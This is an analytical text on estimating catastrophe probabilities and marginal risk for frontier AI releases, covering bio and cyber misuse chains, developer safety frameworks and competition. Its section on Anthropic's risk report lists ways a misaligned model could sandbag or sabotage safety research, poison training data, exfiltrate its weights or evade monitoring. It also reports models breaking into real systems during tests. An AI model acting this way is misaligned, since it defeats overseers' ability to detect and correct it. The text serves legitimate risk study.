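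The Department of Energy also warned against setting weights by dividing 100 points among the attributes according to their importance. It preferred to calculate the weights from pairs of outcomes that the decision-maker considered equally good. Its siting rules ranked the ease and cost of the project last among the considerations for the period before the waste site closed, but *Analysis of MUA Decision Methodology*, a later re-examination of the department's analysis, found that construction cost drove the result for that period. A low-priority attribute can still decide the ranking if the options differ enough on it.

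Decision-makers who can't agree on one set of weights can use a range. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a study of an invasive species, turned an expert's judgements into limits on four weights. The analysts needed to check only eight extreme combinations, because expected utility is linear in the weights and is therefore highest and lowest at those extremes. In the safeguards example, managers who value preventing a death at anything from $5 million to $50 million all reach the same answer.

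### Where $10 million a life comes from

The $10 million is a value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million for a measure that prevents one death on average. Economists estimate this value from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs, what they pay for safer products, and surveys. US government agencies use values of about this size or somewhat higher.

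The value of a statistical life is a price for small changes in risk. Someone who accepts $100 for an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying won't accept $10 million to die for certain, and few people could pay $10 million to escape certain death. So the price stops making sense when the risk to each person is large. At $10 million a life, a 10% chance that everyone on Earth dies would cost about $8,200 trillion, roughly seventy times annual world economic output.

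If the chance of everyone dying is 1 in 10,000, each person's risk is small enough for the method to work. It values avoiding that risk at about $1,000 per person, or $8.2 trillion for the world. But this covers only what people would pay to protect themselves. It doesn't account for nobody being left to have children.

### Valuing extinction

Keeney and Nair dealt with a small version of this problem. They recorded the percentage of salmon lost in each stream as well as the number of salmon in the stream, because each stream's fish had a distinct ancestry, and losing all 2,000 in one stream was worse than losing 2,000 out of 50,000 in another. How much worse human extinction is than a catastrophe that leaves survivors depends on whether people who don't yet exist count.

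On one view, only existing people count, because someone who is never born loses nothing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows from this view, leaving the interests of future generations for later work. He compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

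(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97% if the thousandth year of a life counts as much as the fiftieth. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Now suppose that future generations count equally, and that without superintelligence 100 million people would be born each year for a million years, each living for 80 years. Their lives would total 8,000 trillion years. The 8 billion people alive today would live about 11 trillion years in total if each lived for 1,400 years. If a successful launch lengthens only the lives of people already alive, launching is worth the risk only when x is below about 0.14%, or 1 in 700.

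The limit falls from 97% to 0.14% only because more people count. But the lower figure depends heavily on what superintelligence would do for later generations. If a successful launch made the whole future 10% better, the limit would rise to about 9%. The developer may also be able to wait and launch more safely. Bostrom cites his 2003 work showing that, if future generations count, even very long delays can in theory be best when they reduce the risk of extinction.

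Both views have awkward implications. If only existing people count, a generation that happily agreed to have no children, and so ended humanity, would have done nothing wrong. This view also complicates ordinary long-term policy, because today's decisions affect who has children with whom, and therefore who is born. Most of the people who might suffer from badly buried nuclear waste in 300 years would never have been born under a different energy policy, so it is hard to say the policy made them worse off.

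Counting future people equally avoids these problems, but then a tiny change in the risk of extinction can outweigh almost anything that happens to people now. The size of the effect also depends on a guess about how many people will ever live. More data about AI won't settle which view is right, so an analyst should rank the options under both. If the rankings differ, the decision-maker has to choose between the views.

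### The $10 trillion catastrophe

At $10 million each, the million deaths in the running example amount to a loss of $10 trillion, about a third of what the US economy produces in a year.

Adding the output that the dead would have produced would mostly be double counting, because the amount people will pay to stay alive already reflects the life they expect to lead on their earnings. If each of the dead would have earned $40,000 a year for another 30 years, the addition would be $1.2 trillion. The analyst can add what the victims would have contributed to everyone else, such as taxes beyond the cost of the public services they used. Destroyed property and injuries to survivors are also separate losses. If level 3 of the scale for losing control included deaths from a failed electricity grid, those deaths would also be double counted, because they would fall under two attributes.

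The $10 trillion leaves out injuries, property damage, survivors' grief, and any harm to institutions or human control. It also counts a million deaths in one disaster as no worse than a million separate deaths, although such a disaster would overwhelm hospitals and might start a war. These omissions make the figure too low. But $10 million per death is far more than people in poor countries would pay for the same reduction in risk, because they have less to spend. The impartial planner still uses $10 million for every death, wherever it happens.

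Whether future generations count makes little direct difference here, since a million people are only about 0.01% of the world's population. It could matter much more if the disaster might lead to human extinction. If the chance of that were 1 in 10,000, and 100 trillion people would otherwise be born, the expected loss would be 10 billion future lives, ten thousand times the number of people killed in the disaster itself.

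## Estimating the probability of catastrophe under each option

The hypothetical developer has put a price on a catastrophe. It now needs the conditional catastrophe probability, which is the chance of a catastrophe within the year under each of its five options. Analysts can't estimate this by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because AI has not yet helped kill a million people. Instead, they split the catastrophe into steps that experts know something about.

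### Multiplying along a chain

Suppose the catastrophe is an attack with an engineered virus. The table gives invented probabilities for one year of general access. Each is the probability of that step given that all the steps above it have happened.

| Step | What must happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can give attackers help they lack and can't easily get elsewhere | 0.5 |
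| Access | A group that wants to cause mass death can use the model | 0.8 |
| Attempt | The group tries to build a virus with the model's help | 0.2 |
| Safeguard failure | Filters and monitoring fail to stop the group | 0.1 |
| Success | The group makes a working virus and releases it | 0.1 |
| Failed response | Health authorities fail to contain it before a million people die | 0.5 |

Multiplying the six numbers gives 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

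The options differ because they change different probabilities in the chain. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can remove the safeguards. Raising the probability of safeguard failure to 0.975, with the other probabilities unchanged, brings the total to 0.39%, nearly ten times as high. Limiting the model to vetted partners would mainly lower the probability of access.

The multiplication is correct only if each probability really does take the earlier steps as given. In practice, an analyst may ask one group of specialists how often safeguards fail and another how often attacks succeed, then multiply the answers. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert. Experts get past the safeguards 82% of the time and have a 55% chance of making the virus work. For amateurs the figures are 2% and 5%. Both averages come to 10%, and multiplying them gives 1%. But most of the attackers who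 get past the safeguards are experts, who are also much more likely to succeed. The true chance of both is:

0.1 × 0.82 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 4.6%

With this figure in the chain, the risk is 0.18% instead of 0.04%. Dependence can also make naive multiplication overestimate the risk, for example if the groups keenest on mass murder tend to be the least competent. But often a single cause, such as a skilled attacker or a badly run company, leads to several failures, and then naive multiplication underestimates the risk.

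Adding steps to a chain also tends to lower the estimate, whatever the facts are, because people hesitate to give any step a probability as high as 0.98. Ten steps at 0.7 each multiply to less than 3%.

An analyst can also define a step too narrowly. Estimating safeguard failure only from how often testers trick the filters leaves out the chance that nobody has switched the filters on. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's contractors worked without those filters for eleven months and held 133 million chats in that time.

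### Estimates for biological and cyber attacks

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, but fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on closed models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most of the experts didn't expect models to match the virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in a test in 2025.

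These figures need adjusting before use in a decision model. The survey's threshold is 100,000 deaths, and only some of those epidemics would kill a million. If one in three did, 1.5% would become 0.5%. More importantly, the experts estimated how dangerous the world would be once such models existed, but a developer needs to know how much its own choice changes the danger. That depends on what other models attackers could use. The forecasts are also very hard to check, because even if 1.5% is right, decades will probably pass without such an epidemic.

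One AI safety researcher made a rougher estimate in 2025 of the effect of open weights alone. By this estimate, there would be about 100,000 more expected deaths a year if developers published models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons than if they kept such models behind strong safeguards. The researcher started from Covid, which killed around 30 million people, and assumed that publication raises the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would account for only 30,000 deaths, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase of 0.33 points, or some chance of a pandemic much worse than Covid. The researcher called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

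For comparison, epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year between 1900 and 2023, which would be about 2.4 million people a year now. The estimated deaths would add about 4% to that. The estimate therefore isn't absurdly high, but it could still be wrong.

Different probabilities of catastrophe can also give the same expected number of deaths. A 0.33% chance of 30 million deaths and a 10% chance of one million both give about 100,000, so the analyst has to state both the probability and the death toll. Even at 100,000 expected deaths a year, the researcher thought publishing such models was probably still worthwhile, because it would help outsiders do safety research and so reduce a larger risk of AI takeover later.

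Cyberattacks are common enough to provide some real data. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, built nine models of different kinds of attack, which Barrett, Murray and colleagues describe in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each one splits yearly harm into four factors:

harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers then estimated how each factor changes as AI models get better at Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. Some estimates came from human experts, who could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. Others came from language models playing the part of experts. The researchers drew values at random from the resulting ranges many times to produce a spread of possible totals. In the results, AI made attacks faster and more effective and brought more targets within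 reach.

Because this kind of model multiplies its factors together, small increases in each one can produce a large increase in harm. Suppose 100 groups each make five attacks a year, 4% of attacks succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. The expected harm is $40 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the expected harm rises about fivefold, to roughly $200 million a year.

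Linking harm to test scores lets an analyst update the estimate whenever a new model comes out. But the link comes from expert judgement, and it stops being useful once models solve nearly every task on the test, because a much stronger model can't score much higher. The results also mostly cover financial losses. Estimating the probability of a million deaths would require modelling how the harm spreads through hospitals or power grids, for which there is much less data.

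### Anthropic's breakdown of misalignment

The biological and cyber estimates assume that a person wants to do harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a breakdown for misalignment, where the model itself does something its developer would object to. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, and considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe:

- holding back effort across safety research in general
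- sabotaging particular pieces of safety research
- planting flaws in code for later misaligned models to use
- poisoning the data that will train later models
- copying its own weights out of the company and running independently
- running inside the company without anyone monitoring it
- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

Anthropic treats total risk as a sum. One term is for pathways missing from the list, and another is for misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose. The rest is misalignment that arises by accident and acts through the eight pathways. Anthropic splits this into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (it appears across a broad range of situations), and unknown misalignment that depends on context. For each of these:

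risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm nobody prevents

The company rates the factors in words:

| Misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with probability | Low |

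Most of these ratings rely on a claim that isn't in the table, which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are abilities to deliberately get round the methods Anthropic uses to check and control the models. Anthropic has looked for dangerous behaviour and hasn't found it, which is good evidence unless the models can hide such behaviour, in which case it is much weaker. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false, and the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

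So the factors depend on one another, as the safeguards and the attackers' skill do in the virus example. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to the "somewhat low" in the second row on these grounds. If pervasive misalignment exists, the company has failed to detect it, and a company that hasn't detected a problem is unlikely to have prevented the harm. This seems right, because the share not prevented has to be estimated for a world where Anthropic's checks have already failed, and it is hard to see why it would be low there.

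The argument about prevention has a similar weakness. Anthropic reasons that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that many of these would happen where the company is monitoring, so staff would catch at least one. If, for illustration, monitoring catches each attempt 20% of the time, the chance of missing all of 20 attempts is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But this assumes that the chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others. If there is a 10% chance that all the attempts happen in a system nobody monitors, the chance of missing every one rises to about 11%.

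thezvi points to a real lapse. Anthropic ran about 141,000 tests in which its models could have reached the internet without the company intending it, and noticed that some had broken into real systems only when events at OpenAI prompted a review.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) comes from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. A review like this can find gaps in the report's reasoning but can't check the underlying evidence.

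Anthropic argues that the risk from the eight pathways is very low, but it rated the risk "low", one step higher, because it had become less certain. In February it had rated the risk "very low", and Axios reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change.

### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a model fails a test with probability p, and testers run n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, you can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.3% for a thousand tests.

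Even this ideal result isn't much use for very rare events. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other internal runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about, and none was a catastrophe. If the transcripts were independent and representative, the rate of catastrophe would be below about 6 in a billion per transcript. At a billion customer conversations a day, that limit would still allow about 2,300 catastrophes a year.

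The transcripts aren't independent either. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Running a test again mostly repeats the same situation, so it adds little information. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how alike the results for one task are. With 141,000 runs spread over 100 invented tasks and ρ = 0.1, the runs are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.002% to 0.3%.

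The 3/n rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff found these transcripts only in August, while collecting material to share with METR.

How often a model fails also depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts and nine in 43 runs measure different things, and an analyst can't average them into a rate for ordinary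 use without knowing how often ordinary use resembles each setting.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's alignment researchers chose their main case studies from transcripts where the model never mentioned being in a test, but said this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. They added that a simulation never perfectly matches real use.

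Searching harder for dangerous inputs only partly helps. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises the concern that there are too many possible inputs to find every one that leads to catastrophic behaviour. The center is looking for ways to estimate the probability of such behaviour without finding an input that causes it.

Evidence from real use avoids some of these problems because it comes from customers' actual requests, which tests can only approximate. METR (2026) found several of the supporting claims in Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 weak, and based its own view of the risk partly on the lack of incidents since the model's release. But a short period without incidents can't rule out rare failures, and a model that would misbehave only given a better opportunity would produce the same record.

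### When the argument itself is wrong

A developer might respond to the limits of testing by arguing from theory that a catastrophe is nearly impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), show why a very small number from such an argument deserves little trust. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

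The argument supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a developer's safety case puts the risk from internal use at 1 in a million. There is a 1% chance that the case contains a serious error, and if it does, the risk is 1%. The total is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

That is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the risk estimated in the safety case. If the developer refined the safety case until that estimate fell to 1 in a billion, the total risk would fall by only about 1%. Halving the chance of a serious error would cut the total by nearly half.

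Serious errors happen even in careful work. In 1954, American physicists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, and it contributed a great deal. Checking their arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the assumption.

P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, is hard to estimate. A flawed argument doesn't make the model dangerous, and the true risk might even be lower than the argument claimed. The analyst has to rely on what they would have believed without the argument, which may be very little for a new kind of AI system. Still, an analyst who reports only the argument's figure of 1 in a million is in effect assuming that the argument can't be wrong.

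### Catastrophes missing from the list

Chains and safety cases deal with catastrophes that somebody has thought of, whereas *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from those that nobody has. It sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on history counts only the first group, and so tends to underestimate the risk from a new technology.

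Under one proposal, a team writes detailed accounts of how an AI catastrophe could unfold, including what might have stopped it. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, the writers start on new scenarios, and the process repeats. Each round identifies some catastrophes that nobody had imagined before.

The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. A federal programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a street corner in Atlanta, at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and the wind is blowing from the southwest at 5 to 10 miles an hour. With this much detail, an insurer can look up which of its insured buildings are downwind.

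But in this exercise insurers estimate only the damage if the bomb goes off, not the probability that it will, which is harder to estimate for AI. A scenario with an exact street corner and wind speed has almost no chance of happening. The underwriters have to price the whole class of similar attacks, and someone has to decide which attacks belong in it.

Carpenter and colleagues model losses with a compound Poisson process, which insurers also use. Catastrophes occur at random at an average yearly rate, and each causes a random amount of damage. The expected yearly loss is the rate multiplied by the average damage. If the writers think of a new kind of catastrophe that would kill a million people, and the underwriters estimate its rate at 1 in 2,000 a year, the expected yearly loss rises by 500 deaths.

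This could raise the estimate every time someone imagines a new catastrophe, and vivid stories tend to seem more likely than they are. Carpenter and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the underwriters independent of the writers. They expect the process to reduce excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because underwriters can give an implausible story a very low probability. They base this on a mathematical model, and whether real underwriters could estimate the probability of an AI takeover is an open question. Some catastrophes will remain unimagined however many rounds they complete, so an analyst should add an allowance for them and state its size.

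### Probabilities for the five options

The invented developer's analyst settles on these figures for the coming year. They replace the much smaller ones in the earlier invented trees.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 1.00% | Other developers' models, catastrophes nobody has imagined, and a small chance that thieves steal the weights |
| Internal only | 1.01% | Adds 0.01 points in case the safety argument for internal use is wrong |
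| Partners first | 1.02% | Adds 0.01 points for misuse, mostly in the second half of the year |
| General access now | 1.05% | Adds 0.04 points for misuse to the internal figure |
| Open weights now | 1.40% | Adds 0.39 points for misuse to the internal figure |

The misuse figures for general access and open weights come from the virus chain. For the partners-first option, six months of general access would add about half of the 0.04 points, and the analyst assumes that fixing the faults partners find halves that risk again. The table leaves out natural pandemics and wars that don't involve AI because they would raise all five numbers equally.

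The analyst can detect the small differences between these options only by estimating the extra risk directly, one chain at a time. If asked for the total risk under each option, most experts would say "about 1%" for the first four. That would hide the gap of 0.01 percentage points between keeping the model internal and starting with partners, which amounts to 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion. The gaps between the options may hardly change even if the 1.00% is really 3%.

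Releasing open weights raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.35 percentage points over general access, or 3,500 expected deaths if a catastrophe kills exactly one million people. That is far below the 2025 estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year for open-weight models. An analyst who accepted that estimate for this model, and still assumed one million deaths per catastrophe, would have to raise the probability for open weights from 1.40% to about 11%.

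## How much risk this model adds to the total

Nearly all of the 1.00% chance of catastrophe under the sealed option has nothing to do with the invented developer's model, so the developer can't remove it by holding back. It can change only the marginal contribution, which is the catastrophe probability under an option minus the probability under a baseline:

M(a) = P(catastrophe | a) − P(catastrophe | baseline)

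With the sealed option as the baseline, the invented figures become:

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Percentage points added | Expected deaths added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 1.00% | 0 | 0 |
| Internal only | 1.01% | 0.01 | 100 |
| Partners first | 1.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| General access now | 1.05% | 0.05 | 500 |
| Open weights now | 1.40% | 0.40 | 4,000 |

The partners-first option adds 0.002 points in the first half-year, when few outsiders have access. It adds 0.018 points in the second, when everyone has access, even though partners have fixed flaws by then. Internal use accounts for about half of each figure, because the analyst assumes staff give the model little access to company systems until the partner stage is over. So the developer can still call off general access before nine-tenths of the added risk arises.

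Subtracting the risk in the sealed case gives the risk added by using the model. This leaves out the risk added by training it, because thieves could steal even a sealed file, and that risk cancels out when it is present in both cases. A developer still deciding whether to train needs a baseline in which the file doesn't exist.

### Choosing the baseline

The same model can seem to add a lot of risk or very little, depending on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group trying to make a dangerous virus has these chances of success:

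| What the group can use | Chance of success | Gap to the last row |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 4.5 points |
| Models available today | 4% | 1.5 points |
| Those, plus what rivals will release this year | 5% | 0.5 points |
| All of these, plus the new model | 5.5% | – |

The 4.5 points measure what AI as a whole adds, and most of that comes from other companies' models. The 1.5 points include help that rivals' next releases would have given anyway. For a decision about release, 0.5 is the right figure, because the rivals' new models will be available even if the developer holds its own back.

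This baseline is also the hardest to estimate and the easiest to abuse. A developer that expects a rival to publish something just as dangerous next month can justify publishing almost anything now. If the rival takes another year, the developer has caused a year of extra risk that its analysis left out.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists other baselines for frontier AI, including human performance, the company's own previous model, and models from an earlier year. Comparing each model only with the one before lets risk build up unnoticed. If a company accepts any release that adds at most 0.05 percentage points of risk, twenty releases can raise the total by one percentage point without any of them breaking the rule.

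A baseline fixed at one date prevents this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses one in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which concerns whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if the team had, for example, only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline helps show whether the total risk has become too high, but not how much today's decision would change it, so an analyst needs both kinds of baseline.

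### What attackers could do already

In early 2024, people who worried about open weights could show that open language models gave accurate information about dangerous viruses. But so did the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that studies of misuse should estimate the risk that open models add to existing technology, to closed models, or to some other reference point. Their framework has six steps:

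- identify the threat, including who would attack and how
- describe the risk that exists without open models
- describe the existing defences
- give evidence that open models add to the risk
- consider how easily people could defend against the addition
- state the uncertainties and assumptions

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its risk framework to seven earlier studies and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they couldn't show that open models had increased the danger.

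Kapoor and colleagues also tried the framework on two threats. They judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open model. They found clear added harm from fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open models to depict a particular person, which made such images much easier to produce than with Photoshop.

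Their conclusion about software flaws is now out of date. They assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. An analyst who reuses an old estimate of marginal risk should check assumptions like these first.

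The safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI have since published a framework specifically for open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the comparison with existing tools and closed models, but applies it to the most dangerous version that a well-resourced team could make from the weights, rather than to the model as released. It also bases precautions on how far the model is above or below the best closed models. One that surpasses them should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far below needs only light checks. Z.AI released its own GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through its servers, and finally as published weights.

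Distance from the best closed models is a poor guide on its own, though. A closed model may be able to help make a virus but refuse to. An equally capable open model then adds a great deal of risk, because attackers can remove its safeguards. In the running example, the same model adds 0.05 points with general access and 0.40 with open weights. Tse and colleagues allow for this by treating open models as dangerous at a lower level of capability. The best closed models also keep improving, so a model could count as "far below" them and still be more dangerous than anything available two years earlier.

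Both frameworks leave out loss of control. Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. The 0.01 points from internal use in the running example therefore need a separate analysis. Rivals' models don't reduce this added risk, because if a model sabotages its developer's safety research, the damage is no smaller when another company has a similar model.

### Why the contributions don't add up

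Suppose an attacker needs one usable model, and each model's safeguards fail independently with probability 0.10. With n models available, the chance that the attacker can use at least one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Models available | Chance that at least one is usable | Added by the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.081 |

The third model adds 0.081. Because the three are identical, removing any one of them would also lower the total by 0.081. If each developer counted only that amount, together they would count 0.243 of the 0.271 total, and no developer would count the remaining 0.028. The overlap is larger if the same trick works on several models. If it works on either all of them or none, the total risk stays at 0.10 however many models there are, and the second and third add nothing.

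Now suppose any one of the three models is certain to be enough on its own. Removing one would not reduce the risk, so each developer can truthfully report that its model adds none, even though the three models together cause all of it. According to Williams and colleagues, Meta's February 2025 framework counts a model as "critical" only if the threat would not occur without that particular model. None of these three models would qualify.

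Developers' contributions can also add up to more than the total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that people could combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either model allows alone. If an attack needs both models, removing either one prevents it, so each developer contributes 100% of the risk from that attack.

All these figures use but-for attribution, which measures how much the risk would fall if one developer held back and everyone else carried on. The main alternative is the Shapley value, which is the average amount of risk a developer adds across every order in which the developers could have released their models.

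| Case | Total risk | But-for share of each | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each usable with probability 0.10 | 0.271 | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| Three models, any one enough | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Two models, both needed | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Shapley shares always add up to the total, so they suit questions about dividing responsibility, such as how much each company should pay towards pandemic defences. They don't belong in a developer's decision tree, because they don't measure how much the developer's decision changes the risk. If any one of three models is enough to cause the harm, each model's share is a third of the risk, but a developer that gives up its model loses the benefits without reducing the risk at all. And if a fourth company releases an equivalent model, each share falls to a quarter although the world is no safer.

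A developer acting alone should use the but-for figure. A regulator with power over all three companies should instead ask how far the risk would fall if they all held back, which here is from 1 to 0. So the regulator can be right to stop all three releases even though each developer is right that stopping only its own would achieve nothing.

Some harms add up across companies. Williams and colleagues expect accidents, such as bad health advice or help with suicide, to increase with the number of users. A person harmed by one company's chatbot is an additional victim, whatever other chatbots do. The same is true of airlines, and Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

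### Effects on rivals and defenders

A release can change what other developers build and when, though the decision model has so far assumed it doesn't. It shows them that something is possible, and it may take customers from them, which gives them a reason to hurry. They can also copy the released model by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. The copy can pick up much of the original's skill without its filters. If the weights are published, anyone can also study the model's design and build on it. thezvi suggests that worry about speeding up others is one plausible reason for Anthropic to keep Model 2 internal.

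A release can also reduce the risk from other models. Partners-first access, for example, gives security teams a head start on attackers, as it did with Mythos Preview. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights help defenders more, because they can adapt the model and run it on their own computers. The effect on total risk depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers gain access. If a model helped defenders enough, its marginal contribution to risk would be negative.

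These indirect effects can easily outweigh the direct ones. The sealed case has a 1.00% chance of catastrophe, and general access adds 0.05 points. That addition would double if general access also pushed rivals into raising the 1.00% by a twentieth, and disappear if defenders used the model to cut it by a twentieth. For internal use, a change of one hundredth would double or cancel the addition. The running example assumes that rivals do the same thing under every option, so its figures cover only direct effects. That is a large simplification, and nobody has good data to replace it.

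The argument against pausing alone relies on the same arithmetic. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

The argument holds only if the pause costs the developer its lead, whoever takes over is less careful, and the developer would have used the lead to make AI safer. Companies are poor judges of the last two. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking skills, while Anthropic kept using Model 2 internally. An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic's failure to commit to an internal pause would most likely make it the first to reach AGI, meaning AI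 with broadly human-level abilities. So OpenAI could have used Anthropic's argument as a reason not to slow down.

### When every developer calls its share small

One objection to marginal analysis is that every developer can use it to excuse itself. If twenty companies each add 0.05 points, each can call its share small while the total rises by a full point. The usual reply is that one company pausing alone may not lower the total. The objection and the reply can both be true, as the case of three interchangeable models shows. But the reply is only as strong as the evidence that other models would do the same harm.

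Williams and colleagues report that at least six companies' safety frameworks referred to competitors' models in some way by October 2025. They say that a company claiming it can safely relax its safeguards must establish that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk.

Each step is difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it couldn't say for certain whether the model had passed its danger threshold, and judging a rival's model is harder still. Published descriptions of safeguards can also mislead. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for about 50,000 people on its feedback platforms, though anyone comparing companies in late 2025 would have assumed that the filters covered all its models' traffic.

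Even with perfect information, the third step often fails. In the earlier example, three models have safeguards that each fail with probability 0.10, which gives an attacker a 27% chance of finding a usable model. If one company lets its failure probability rise to 0.30, the attacker's chance rises to 43%. If the other two companies then let theirs rise to 0.25, still safer than the first company's, the attacker's chance rises to 61%. Matching a careless rival makes little difference only if attackers can nearly always use the rival's model already.

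In its framework, OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the developer it compares itself with, and the two companies at 0.25 would have kept that promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how lower standards can spread, because a company that lowers its own also lowers the baseline for everyone who measures against it. The paper also reports a counterargument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed standards could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

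### Anthropic's rule

In 2023 Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency". The 2024 version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that with this change Anthropic also starts from weaker future safeguards and adds to them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead, whereas it used to start from strict ones and relax them if competitors did less.

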